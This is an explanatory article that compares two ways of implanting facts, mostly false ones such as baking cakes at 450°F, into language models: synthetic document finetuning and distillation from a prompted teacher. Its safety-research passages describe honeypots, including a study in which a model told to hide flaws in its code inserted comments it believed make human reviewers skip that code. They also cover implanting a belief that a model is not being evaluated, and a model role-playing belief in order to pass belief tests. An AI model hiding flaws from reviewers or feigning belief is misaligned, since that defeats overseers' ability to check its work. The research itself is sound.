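# Teaching language models new facts: distillation from a prompted teacher compared with finetuning on documents

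## What does it mean to teach a model a fact, and why teach it a false one?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train a neural network to predict an enormous amount of writing. Nearly everything the model can report about the world, from capital cities to how long to boil an egg, comes from this training. Researchers sometimes want to add or replace a fact afterwards. They can train the model further on documents written as if the new fact were true. Or they can put the fact in the prompt of a copy of the model and train the original to answer as the copy does. Researchers often use a false fact to test how well such methods work.

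Researchers often use a false claim about baking cakes. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, taught models that a baker should preheat the oven to 450°F (about 230°C) and use frozen butter. The usual advice is 350°F (about 175°C) and butter at room temperature. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a fuller version, in which professional bakers also add a quarter cup of vanilla extract, olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. The claim is harmless and easy to test, and it contradicts advice that appears many times in the web text used to train models.

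### Weights and prompts

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Take a text that begins "For the cake, preheat the oven to". An ordinary model might put 90% on "350" and 1% on "450" (the figures are invented, and treat each number as one token). During training, an algorithm goes through existing text and checks, at each position, what probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, adds up over the positions *t*:

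$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is about 0.1 for a token to which the model assigned a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 for one to which it assigned 1%. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. This kind of training is called next-token prediction. If enough of the text has "450" after that opening, the probability of "450" goes up.

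Pretraining is a model's first, very long training run. Finetuning is any later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most finetuning in this field uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that can be switched off to restore the original model. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, write the trained model as θ′ = θ + Δθ, where θ is the original weights and Δθ is the add-on. Δθ starts at zero, so the two models are identical before training begins. The add-on is small because LoRA represents the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-64 LoRA add-on for it has about half a million.

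The other place to put a fact is the prompt, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. It includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. A prompt affects the model's output for one conversation without changing the weights. Kujanpää and colleagues call knowledge held this way transient, because it is lost when the prompt changes.

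Leaving a fact in the prompt permanently doesn't have the same effect as teaching it, because a model treats a fact it has just read differently from one it learned in pretraining. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put false facts into a marked slot in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the unmodified model went along with a fact, it usually named the prompt as its source. For example, it attributed the temperature for baking a cake to "the provided facts", which someone who simply knew the temperature would not do. In one test on 80 facts, the model followed the fact in 30% of responses, and did so without citing the prompt in only 8%.

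Better prompts help only partly. Slocum and colleagues had a strong model write 20 system prompts for each false fact, each as convincing as it could make them, and kept the most effective one. With these prompts, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, used most of the facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged.

### Two ways into the weights

Document finetuning trains a model by next-token prediction on many texts that state or assume the fact. When another language model writes the texts, the method is usually called synthetic document finetuning, or SDF. The researcher starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, and a language model turns them into news articles, textbook passages and similar documents. Both Wang and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues typically used 40,000 documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly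 Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which reuses the cake claim, reports the same number at about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. The documents need not look like conversations, but the aim is for the model to answer users' questions about cakes as if the claim were true.

The teacher in prompted-teacher distillation is a model that already gives roughly the answers the researcher wants because the description is in its prompt. The student is the model being trained. It usually starts as the same model as the teacher, but it never sees the description. When asked what temperature suits a sponge cake, the teacher puts most of its probability on "450", and training pushes the student towards the same probabilities from the question alone. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general idea as moving the knowledge in the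 prompt into the student's weights. Papers call the method context distillation, prompt distillation or self-distillation. Researchers first used it mainly to train a style, a persona or a set of instructions into a model. Kujanpää and colleagues used it to teach facts from Wikipedia passages, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

Those facts were new to the model, but they weren't designed to contradict what it had already learned. This matters because a student model learning what a newspaper article reported mostly has to add information it lacks, while a model learning the cake claim has to give up an answer it already has. No published study seems to have run both methods on the same false facts, so much of the comparison has to rely on experiments that differ in this and other ways.

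### Belief as behaviour

Researchers in this area say that a model "believes" a fact in a fairly limited sense, which makes no claim about experience. Wang and colleagues define belief loosely as behaving consistently with the fact in a wide range of contexts, and leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Sutradhar and Roger use the word the same way. For example, a model that believes the cake claim answers "450" to a direct question, and also sets the oven to 450°F when asked to write code for a smart oven.

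A model that only pretends to believe a claim can still meet a behavioural definition of belief. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows this in a small experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. It takes a false claim about honey going bad and applies four tests that Wang and colleagues had used to measure belief: two kinds of multiple-choice question, an open question, and a task in which the model reads a true and a false description side by side and says which is more likely. When the system prompt only stated the claim, the model did poorly on three of the tests. When the prompt told the model to pretend to believe the claim, it scored 100% on all four, and stayed at or near 100% when further instructions pushed it back towards the truth.

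So a high score on those tests can't by itself show whether a model's belief has changed or the model is only playing a role. Slocum and colleagues propose a stricter standard, belief depth, which measures how far an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge in how the model uses it, how well it holds up when challenged, and how the model represents it internally. The risk of mistaking role-play for belief seems especially serious for distillation, because the teacher may well be playing along with its prompt, and the student learns to copy whatever the teacher does.

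### Four kinds of false fact

Some falsehoods are much harder to teach than others. The difficulty depends on the model's prior, meaning its beliefs about the matter before training. Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 test facts into four categories, and Sutradhar and Roger use the same four for about ten thousand facts.

| Category | Relation to what the model held before | Example |
|---|---|---|
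| Egregious | Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Sounds plausible, but is false on inspection | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before cutoff | Gets wrong an event from before the end of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the breakaway LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| After cutoff | Invents or alters an event from after the end of the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |

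The cake claim counts as egregious, but the categories are rules of thumb with unclear boundaries. Wang and colleagues had no "subtle" category, so they classed as egregious both the 2024 discovery of a non-existent dwarf planet and the claim that the results of arithmetic depend on where one is standing.

Results are easiest to misread for false facts dated after the training cutoff, which seem like the easy case because nothing in the training data contradicts them. Both teams created many of these facts by taking a surprising real event and writing a version in which it didn't happen, and an unmodified model often assigns a higher probability to this less surprising version anyway. Models also decline many questions about such events because the events fall after the cutoff. On open questions, they declined for this reason about 50% of the time before finetuning and 20% after it, and the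 published scores count only the remaining answers. A high score in this category means little unless it is compared with the unmodified model's score.

### Why teach falsehoods at all?

One reason to teach a false fact is that it makes the effect of training easier to measure, because no model can already know it. Kujanpää and colleagues used real passages, so they had to run the untrained models on the test questions to make sure the answers were new to them. The cake claim needs little such checking, since the unmodified model answers 350°F and a switch to 450°F can be attributed to the training. A model can still guess, though, so the questions need to be written as carefully as the fact. On four-option questions about the implanted facts, Wang and colleagues' unmodified models scored above the 25% expected by chance, apparently because the wording sometimes gave the answer away. The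 unmodified model in the honey experiment scored close to zero nearly everywhere.

Wang and colleagues list several other reasons, which are practical and come from AI safety research. Researchers build test models with a known flaw, called model organisms, to study how the flaw arises and whether anyone can detect it. Teaching such a model false facts helps them control what it believes about itself or its situation. Researchers can also overwrite a model's hazardous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. When Wang and colleagues tried this and then used specially written prompts to get past the model's refusals, the model almost always gave the false version.

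Researchers can also implant beliefs to stage a situation for an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Sutradhar and Roger give the example of making a model believe that it is not being evaluated. A related idea is the honeypot, a false belief chosen so that a misaligned model will reveal itself by acting on it. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide flaws in the code it wrote, and implanted the belief that human reviewers always skip code under a certain kind of comment. The model then sometimes wrote such comments, which in principle would lead a reviewer to the flaw. It did so even though it recognised the belief as false when asked to weigh it against the truth.

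Training may not be necessary for any of this. Wang and colleagues admit that the honeypot worked just as well with the false fact in the system prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to believe whatever appears in a marked slot of its prompt, but in their first trials on alignment tests, the slot did not clearly beat an ordinary system prompt. The argument for implanting beliefs is that stronger models in more realistic settings might notice that a fact in the prompt is false and disregard it. This is plausible but still mostly unproven.

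Researchers use synthetic document finetuning anyway. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, report using it "quite a bit" at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The technique doesn't have to involve falsehoods. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to train good character traits into Google's Gemini 3 Flash, partly with synthetic documents.

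### The objection that this misleads models

Teaching a model that cakes should be baked at 450°F seems like lying to it, an objection Wang and colleagues take seriously. When asked, current models often express discomfort at the idea of learning false things in training. Whether models have preferences, and whether those preferences would deserve moral weight, is an open question in philosophy. Their second concern applies whatever the answer. If models come to expect that people routinely alter their beliefs, they may stop taking people's statements at face value, which would make it harder for a developer to get a model to accept something true.

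They respond by urging caution about using the method outside research, and they recommend that a developer who does apply it to a widely deployed model disclose this. The developer would tell the model that it had been trained this way, without having to say which facts are false, and would announce the decision publicly. Disclosure need not defeat the purpose, since belief in the implanted facts fell only slightly when Slocum and colleagues told document-finetuned models that their finetuning had included something false.

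It is less clear whether disclosure repairs trust. A model that learns its developers planted falsehoods in its training has some reason to doubt the rest of that training. The Alignment Forum post on the honey claim argues that this is a particular problem for people who hope to make deals with AI systems. A developer with a powerful method for implanting beliefs could also implant the belief that it had never built one, so a model would have little reason to rely on any promise, even from an honest developer. The post still concludes that the benefits outweigh this problem, but expresses discomfort about it.

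## How does finetuning on documents put a fact into a model?

Hardly any real text recommends baking cakes at 450°F, so a researcher who wants to teach a model that claim by document finetuning has to create the documents. A language model writes them in several stages, so that they share the fact but differ in almost everything else. Wang and colleagues took most of this pipeline from earlier studies by Greenblatt, Marks and others, and added a final revision step.

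### From one description to 40,000 documents

The pipeline starts with a description of the fact, which SDF papers call the universe context. It covers the fact's background, the reasons for it and some of its consequences. Slocum and colleagues say this detail makes the claim easier to believe and settles questions that a single sentence would leave open. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the length of a year on Earth might have to change, and the documents could contradict each other about this unless the description specifies whether it does.

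One of their descriptions is about the claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. In it, an invented researcher, Dr. Elena Marconi, discovers this in 2018. The description also includes an analysis of 14 million trades, a brain-imaging study, and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions became 23% more accurate once it used the theory.

Next, a language model condenses the description into key facts, short statements that together summarise the belief. For the cake claim, one key fact could be that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, and another that they use frozen butter. The later stages run separately for each key fact, so each detail gets its own documents.

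For each key fact, the model lists document types in which the fact might naturally appear online. The oven temperature, for example, could appear in a recipe blog, a pastry-school handbook or an oven manual. The model then expands each type into more specific document ideas, such as a handbook chapter for first-year students on why their sponge cakes come out pale. Finally, it writes several documents from each idea.

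One description can yield tens of thousands of documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adapts the pipeline and uses 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type, and 1 to 10 documents per idea, which comes to 33,000 ideas and at least as many documents. Most of the writing happens in the last stage, so researchers can save money by using a cheaper model there. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the description, the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 listed the document types, and the small Haiku 4.5 wrote about 56,000 documents for one of the two experiments.

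In the revision step, a model criticises each document and rewrites it to be more realistic and more consistent with the description. First drafts sometimes contained placeholders such as "[Name here]", and some stated the true fact. A cake document that recommends 350°F, for example, trains the model towards the answer the researcher wants to replace.

Wang and colleagues first reported that revision made a drastic difference, and that the model believed some facts only when the documents had been revised. In June 2025 they added a correction. A bug had kept the description from the model that wrote the first drafts, so the drafts were unusually inconsistent and revision was fixing those inconsistencies. With the bug fixed, revision still helps, but less. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision increases belief, while a second leaves it unchanged or lowers it slightly.

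The finished texts can assert a fact quite forcefully. Slocum and colleagues give an example about cakes, from a variant of the pipeline that produces conversations with an assistant instead of documents. The assistant calls 450°F the definitive temperature among professional bakers, explains it in terms of crust, caramelisation and molecular interactions, and refers the user to *Professional Baking*, a real textbook by Wayne Gisslen.

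### What the training step does

Finetuning on the documents uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, with the loss summed over all the documents. The loss does not mark statements as true or false, and the model has no question to answer. The model predicts the cake documents better if it assigns a high probability to bakers using very hot ovens.

The effect on a single token is easy to work out. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score $z_v$ for every token *v* in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. If the document continues with the token $x_t$, the loss at that position changes with each score as follows:

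$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = x_t]$$

The last term is 1 for the token that comes next in the document and 0 for every other token. Training moves each score against this slope. Suppose again that the original model puts 90% on "350" and 1% on "450" after "preheat the oven to", and the document has "450". Training then pushes the score of "450" up with a strength of 0.99 and the score of "350" down with a strength of 0.90. Once the model gives "450" a probability of 90%, the upward push falls to 0.1.

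So each document changes the model most through words the model didn't expect, and hardly at all through words it already predicts well. This is useful for teaching a false fact, because the model doesn't expect the false details. But finetuning also pushes the model towards everything else that is unusual about the documents, including the names they overuse, their tone, and the fact that they are all about cakes. Most of the design choices below address one of these unwanted effects.

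Wang and colleagues usually train a LoRA add-on of rank 64 for one epoch, meaning one pass through the documents. They used between 10,000 and 80,000 documents, and belief increased with the number of documents in every model they tried. For Llama 3.3 70B, it also helped to train for more epochs or to train all the weights instead of an add-on. Sutradhar and Roger also used one epoch to train their ordinary SDF models, which they used for comparison, on 10,000 documents per fact. Slocum and colleagues found that a rank-1 add-on, the smallest possible, did much worse than rank 64 after one epoch but performed strongly after ten.

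Researchers also have to decide at what stage of a model's development to finetune it on documents. Slocum and colleagues start with a model that its developer has already trained as a chat assistant. This is convenient, but such a model is normally trained on conversations at this stage, and training it on raw documents can make it add stray text to the end of an answer. The alternative is to start with a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes SDF in this form. It uses documents that fit its written principles for Claude, and lists this as one of three steps for aligning the model.

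OpenAI's finetuning service trained models only on an assistant's replies, so Wang and colleagues submitted conversations in which the user's whole message was a short tag and the assistant's reply was the document. This implanted the false facts more strongly than their usual method did, but it also did more harm to the models' other abilities.

### Why one statement is not enough

Writing one good document and training on it many times would take much less work than writing many documents, but most of the ways a model can get better at predicting one document don't help it answer questions about cakes. For example, the model can learn that "450" follows one particular sequence of words. That lowers the loss on the document, but a user who asks how to bake a birthday cake won't use that sequence.

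With thousands of differently worded documents, links of this kind stop helping. A change to the weights that improves predictions across a recipe blog, an oven manual and a student handbook has to depend on something they share, such as the subject of oven temperatures for cakes. The user's question shares that subject too. This explanation is a plausible inference from how training works, and the evidence for it comes from experiments that vary the documents and then test the model.

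Researchers first met this problem when teaching models true information. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) wanted models to learn from small collections of specialist text. These collections state each fact once or a few times, while models seem to need hundreds or thousands of varied statements. They therefore had a language model write many new texts that connect the people, places and ideas in the originals in different ways. Synthetic data in earlier work builds on existing texts, as Wang and colleagues point out, but a false fact usually has no such texts to build on.

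Slocum and colleagues tested the value of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many distinct prompts produced them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the description. Variety made little difference on direct questions about the fact, but a large difference when the model had to apply the fact somewhere else. In one such question, the model had to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

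Wang and colleagues had seen half of this pattern earlier. A million tokens of paraphrased descriptions worked about as well as a million tokens of revised documents when the model had to weigh the false description against the true one. Paraphrase is apparently enough to make a model agree with a claim, but varied settings matter more for getting the model to use it. Slocum and colleagues also tested passages that simply explained the false fact, with no fictional setting or special formatting. These worked less well than documents with the same total number of tokens.

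Repeating the same documents differs from repeating the same fact, and the findings on its effects are mixed. Slocum and colleagues held the amount of training fixed and reduced the number of unique documents, so that the model saw each one more often. This did no harm for the more plausible facts, but it weakened belief in egregious ones. For example, belief in one such claim, that certain comments make code reviewers skip what follows, dropped from 80% to 50% on open questions when the model trained on 2,000 documents about twenty times each instead of on 40,000 documents once.

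Apollo Research got a more favourable result from repetition. It fixed the training budget at about 20.5 million tokens and compared one, three, five and seven epochs. In several experiments, three epochs gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour, even though the model saw only a third as many unique documents as with one epoch. The two findings may differ because Apollo's facts were fairly plausible, like its example that European regulators prefer a cautious style of programming. But this is only a guess, since the models and documents also differed.

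### When the generator repeats itself

A language model asked for 40,000 documents may produce many similar ones, because language models overuse certain names and phrases. Apollo's researchers found at one point that the name "Sarah Chen" occurred 439,000 times in their synthetic data. A model trained on this data will get very good at predicting the name, which doesn't help it learn the fact.

They fixed this by adding what they call an "anti-universe" to the prompt, which lists names, phrases and other patterns that the documents must avoid. They also put randomly generated names into the prompts so that the generator did not rely only on its default patterns. More generally, they recommend generating about five documents first, reading them, and correcting the description and the prompt before scaling up.

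*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) takes more systematic precautions. Its documents teach a model that a certain animal, such as the bear, is the most beloved in the world. Each request to the generator specifies where in the document the animal comes up and how much the document says about it, which keeps the texts from all following the same template. Filters then remove texts that are inconsistent with the belief, texts whose opening words recur elsewhere, and near-duplicates. About 8,000 of the 10,000 documents for each animal remain. The pipeline for *Shallow Beliefs* instead filtered and resampled the lists of document types and ideas before generating any full documents.

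### Consistency counts for more than realism

Varied documents still have to be consistent about the fact. Slocum and colleagues started with deliberately poor documents that were vague, sometimes contradicted the description, and showed obvious signs of machine writing. They then had a model revise the set to improve one quality at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the description or more direct in stating its content substantially increased the finetuned model's belief in the fact. Making them more realistic had much less effect. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues saw in their revision step, which made documents more consistent and, according to model ratings, less realistic.

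A document's apparent authority has little effect on how strongly a model believes the facts in it. Slocum and colleagues replaced the fictional people and institutions in their documents with famous ones, then with other plausible fictional ones, and then removed them altogether. None of these changes affected belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

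Synthetic documents taught new events to a model about as well as real news articles did, and sometimes better. Wang and colleagues had to use true facts for this comparison, since only those have real coverage. They collected news articles about events after the model's training cutoff, then trained one model on the articles and another on synthetic documents. The real articles were about twice as long on average, so the researchers matched the two training sets by number of tokens rather than number of documents.

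Realism still matters for some purposes. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, presumably because the generator was writing about surprising things. As a result, asking a finetuned model whether it had any surprising beliefs often elicited the implanted fact. This is a problem for anyone building a model with a hidden flaw for others to find, so Slocum and colleagues recommend checking that the generated documents don't call the facts surprising. The prompt in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* guards against this by requiring the belief to appear only as ordinary background knowledge.

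*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that recent work commonly uses much the same recipe. Researchers start with one central description, draw a list of explicit facts or values from it, and produce many documents that each reinforce some of these in different settings without contradicting each other.

### Keeping the fact out of unrelated answers

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely in every context. Slocum and colleagues found roughly this effect, which they call increased salience. One of their false facts was that an advisory committee of the US drug regulator unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. After plain SDF on this fact, a model could bring up Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues use two methods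 to reduce this effect.

They first mix in ordinary web pages from C4, a large public collection, at a ratio of one page to each synthetic document. A model that expected cakes everywhere would predict these pages badly, so the habit no longer pays. Then they put a short fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and mask it, which means leaving it out of the loss. If *c* is the tag, the loss on a synthetic document becomes

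$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where the sum covers only the tokens after the tag. The model reads the tag but never has to predict it. During training, the tag is a reliable sign that a document about the fact is coming, so the model can learn to start on the subject when it sees the tag and not otherwise. Users never type the tag.

The model still gives the false answer when asked about cakes without the tag, probably because the tag matters mostly at the opening of a document, where nothing else shows the subject. By the time the text reaches "preheat the oven to", the preceding words have made the subject clear and the tag adds little, so the model can learn which temperature to give without depending on the tag. Slocum and colleagues offer a similar account, in which the tag hides the fact in most contexts while the model still trains on many tokens that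 reinforce it.

The experiments support using web pages and a masked tag together. Web pages alone reduced unprompted mentions of the fact, and adding the masked tag reduced them further. With the tag but no web pages, mentions went up again. When the tag was left unmasked and the model was trained to predict it, the model's belief in the fact fell, most clearly when it had to reason about consequences or compare the true and false descriptions.

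They tried several alternatives, such as masking the first third of each document or beginning it with a masked summary, and some of these also weakened the belief. They also tried penalizing the model for drifting from the original model's predictions on ordinary web text. This reduced mentions only when the penalty had a very large weight, and even then it worked less well than the tag. Cutting the synthetic documents from 40,000 to 8,000 reduced mentions too, but it weakened the belief. A model trained with the final recipe still brings up the subject somewhat more often than the original did.

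### Making the model bring the fact up

Apollo Research had the opposite problem when it implanted facts to test whether they change what a model does, for instance in a programming task. Its models could recall a fact when asked directly but often failed to recall it in the middle of a task, so it didn't affect their decisions. A finetuning recipe that makes the fact less likely to come up unprompted makes this worse.

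So they dropped the tag, and in some experiments they dropped the web text too. They advise keeping the web text if the fact should be unobtrusive, but say it may be worth leaving out if the model needs to act on the fact. The rest of their recipe is close in total size to that of Slocum and colleagues, but they divide the total differently.

| | Slocum and colleagues | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
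| Main models | Llama 3.3 70B | OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b |
| Synthetic documents | 40,000 | About 9,600 for a single epoch |
| Average length | About 500 tokens | About 2,100 tokens |
| Total | About 20 million tokens | About 20.5 million tokens |
| Masked tag | Yes | No |
| Web text | One page per synthetic document | None in some experiments |
| LoRA rank | 64 | 32 |

Apollo's researchers concede that shorter documents might give more variety for the same number of tokens, and they don't claim that longer ones are better.

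Documents that matched the test more closely produced larger improvements. Suppose the test asks a model to reorganise a TypeScript program. The model may not recall a document about regulators preferring cautious programming, but it is much more likely to recall one about regulators requiring specific error-handling code when somebody reorganises a TypeScript program. A closer match makes the fact easier to retrieve, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. As the match gets closer, the model's behaviour becomes weaker evidence that it has drawn a conclusion from a belief about regulators, because it may simply be following an instruction it learned in training.

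In the most extreme version, the team put prompts copied from the test at the start of the training documents. This raised recall more than anything else they tried. It worked well with some models, but others began to write like web documents and became much worse assistants, and the team has largely stopped using it.

They also looked for a way to strengthen the fact without more training, by exaggerating the effect of a small amount of SDF while the model is answering. At each step, they took the finetuned model's scores for the next token and moved them further away from the original model's scores:

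$$z = z_{\text{SDF}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{SDF}} - z_{\text{original}})$$

A larger α gives a stronger push. The method had some effect, but the gain over training a little longer was too small to justify having to run two models at once.

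## How does distillation from a prompted teacher put a fact into a model?

Document finetuning requires training text that states the fact or at least assumes it. In prompted-teacher distillation, the fact is in the teacher's prompt, and the student can train on ordinary questions, such as what temperature suits a sponge cake. The student learns from the difference between its own answer and the teacher's.

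### The procedure

The researcher starts with a description, which can be the same kind of text that starts the document pipeline, and collects questions it bears on. Kujanpää and colleagues usually had the model they were about to train write the questions, with the source passage in its prompt. They sampled at a high temperature, which makes less probable words more likely, so that the questions would vary. The same model then answered each question, again with the passage in its prompt. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) used a conversation between two copies of a model, in which one asks about a long document and the other replies. Other researchers replace the questions with the openings of sentences. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) instead splits a document, using the first part as the description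 and the rest as the text to match.

The teacher then reads the description, the question and the answer, while the student reads only the question and the answer. At each position in the answer, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, without generating any text themselves. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

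The teacher and student don't require two models in memory if the student is the original model plus a LoRA add-on. The same network is the teacher when the add-on is switched off and the description is in the prompt.

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) gives a very small example. The teacher's prompt contains one sentence of the form "X's R is Y", where X and Y are made of randomly generated nonsense words, and the student gets only the question "What is X's R?". Because the words are random, any correct answer the student gives after training must come from the training.

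In the procedure described so far, a model that has the description writes the answers. The student can instead write them itself, as in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026). *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that this works less well for teaching a model the contents of documents.

### Measuring the distance between two models

To make the student match the teacher, the training algorithm needs a number for how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If *P* is the teacher's set of probabilities for the next token and *Q* is the student's, the divergence from teacher to student is

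$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where the sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. The logarithm compares the two models' probabilities for one token, and the factor *P(v)* gives most weight to tokens that the teacher considers likely. The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly, and otherwise positive. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The order matters, since swapping teacher and student generally gives a different number.

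The loss for one answer adds up the divergences at all its positions. With *d* for the description, *q* for the question and $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ for the tokens of the answer, it is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid d, q, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) \,\big\|\, Q(\cdot \mid q, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\big)$$

The description *d* appears only on the teacher's side. Eyuboglu and colleagues use a sum like this one, while Kujanpää and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens so that long answers don't count more than short ones.

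Suppose the question is what temperature to bake a cake at, and the answer so far is "Preheat the oven to". The table gives invented probabilities for the next token and treats all temperatures other than 450 and 350 as a single token.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the divergence | Slope for the student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.05 | −0.89 |
| 350 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 | +0.90 |
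| Other | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The first contribution is 0.90 × log(0.90 / 0.01), or about 4.05, and the three contributions add up to about 3.91 nats. Nearly all of the divergence comes from the token to which the teacher assigns a probability of 0.90 and the student assigns 0.01.

The last column shows how the loss changes with the student's score $z_v$ for each token:

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z_v} = Q(v) - P(v)$$

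For "450" this is 0.01 − 0.90 = −0.89. So training raises "450", lowers "350" by almost the same amount, and barely changes the other temperatures. The formula is the same as for document finetuning, except that the teacher's probabilities replace the ones and zeros. Distillation therefore stops raising the student's probability of "450" at 90%, whereas finetuning on a document containing "450" would keep raising it towards 100%.

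### Soft targets and sampled answers

The teacher's full set of probabilities at each position is called a soft target. A simpler method trains the student only on the text of the teacher's answer, using next-token prediction, just as in finetuning on a document. The single token the teacher wrote at each position is called a hard target. Hard targets are the only option when a researcher can see a model's text but not its probabilities, as with some commercial models.

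On average, the two kinds of target push the student the same way. Suppose the teacher finishes the sentence about the oven many times. It writes "450" 90% of the time, and the slope for that token's score is then 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. The other 10% of the time it writes another temperature, and the slope is +0.01. The average is −0.89, which a soft target gives in one step. But one in twenty of the teacher's answers contains "350", and training on that answer pushes the student back towards its original answer.

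Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, avoid hard targets for this reason, saying that they waste information and make the updates noisy. Kujanpää and colleagues add that a student would need an enormous number of sampled answers to learn that some tokens should have a low probability, while a soft target includes this directly. They also divide both models' scores by 2 before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution so that unlikely tokens count for more. In the cake example, the teacher's probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 would become about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16.

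Soft targets also make mistakes in the answers less harmful. If a sampled answer contains "400", a student trained on hard targets learns to write "400". With soft targets, the teacher puts 90% probability on "450" at that position, and the student learns that instead. The stray "400" affects only the text both models read before predicting the next token, where the teacher's targets may train the student to recover from the error. Kujanpää and colleagues can therefore sample varied, slightly erratic answers for distillation, while they sample much more cautiously for ordinary finetuning.

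Soft targets require storage or extra computation, because a vocabulary often has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and a soft target has a number for each of them at every position. Snell and colleagues approximate the soft target by drawing 100 tokens from the teacher's distribution. One can also keep only the most likely tokens and group the rest together.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the two kinds of target on the same text. Their models had to translate between English and Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using what they had learned from a textbook on it. With next-token prediction on the generated conversations, the translations scored 24.9 on chrF, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. With distillation, they scored 33.5. This is good evidence that the soft targets themselves help, but unlike in ordinary finetuning, the researchers left the weights unchanged and trained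 a KV cache, a stored version of the internal state a model has after reading a text.

### Where the learning signal falls

When training begins, the teacher and the student have the same weights, so their answers differ only because of the description in the teacher's prompt. Where the description doesn't change the teacher's predictions, the divergence is zero, and so is the gradient on every score.

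For the first word of a reply about cakes, the teacher and the student might both give "Preheat" 60% and "Set" 40%, because the description doesn't affect this choice. If a document begins with "Set", next-token prediction raises the score of "Set" with a strength of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, even though this teaches the model nothing about ovens. In distillation, the slope is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The two models keep agreeing through "the oven to", then differ sharply over the number. Document finetuning also trains the model on the tokens other than the number, except any that the researcher masks.

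*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) took sentences about things too recent for a small model to know, and measured how well the model predicted each token with and without a one-sentence definition in its prompt. Predictions usually changed most for words that also appeared in the definition, but they also changed for some words that followed from it. For example, the definition of the Padma Bridge places it in Bangladesh but doesn't mention the capital, Dhaka. Adding the definition to the prompt raised the probability of the first part of "Dhaka" from about 0.1% to 1.5%, while the probability of "asset" in the same test sentence hardly changed. These results cover only the token that actually came next, so they don't measure the divergence itself, but they suggest that the training signal falls mainly on tokens that the definition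 helps predict.

However, the student is trained to reproduce every change the description makes to the teacher's behavior, which may include more than the fact. If the teacher attributes the fact to its prompt, as Sutradhar and Roger's unmodified model often did, the student will learn to cite a prompt it doesn't have. A long description could also make the teacher more formal or more likely to talk about baking, and the student would learn that too.

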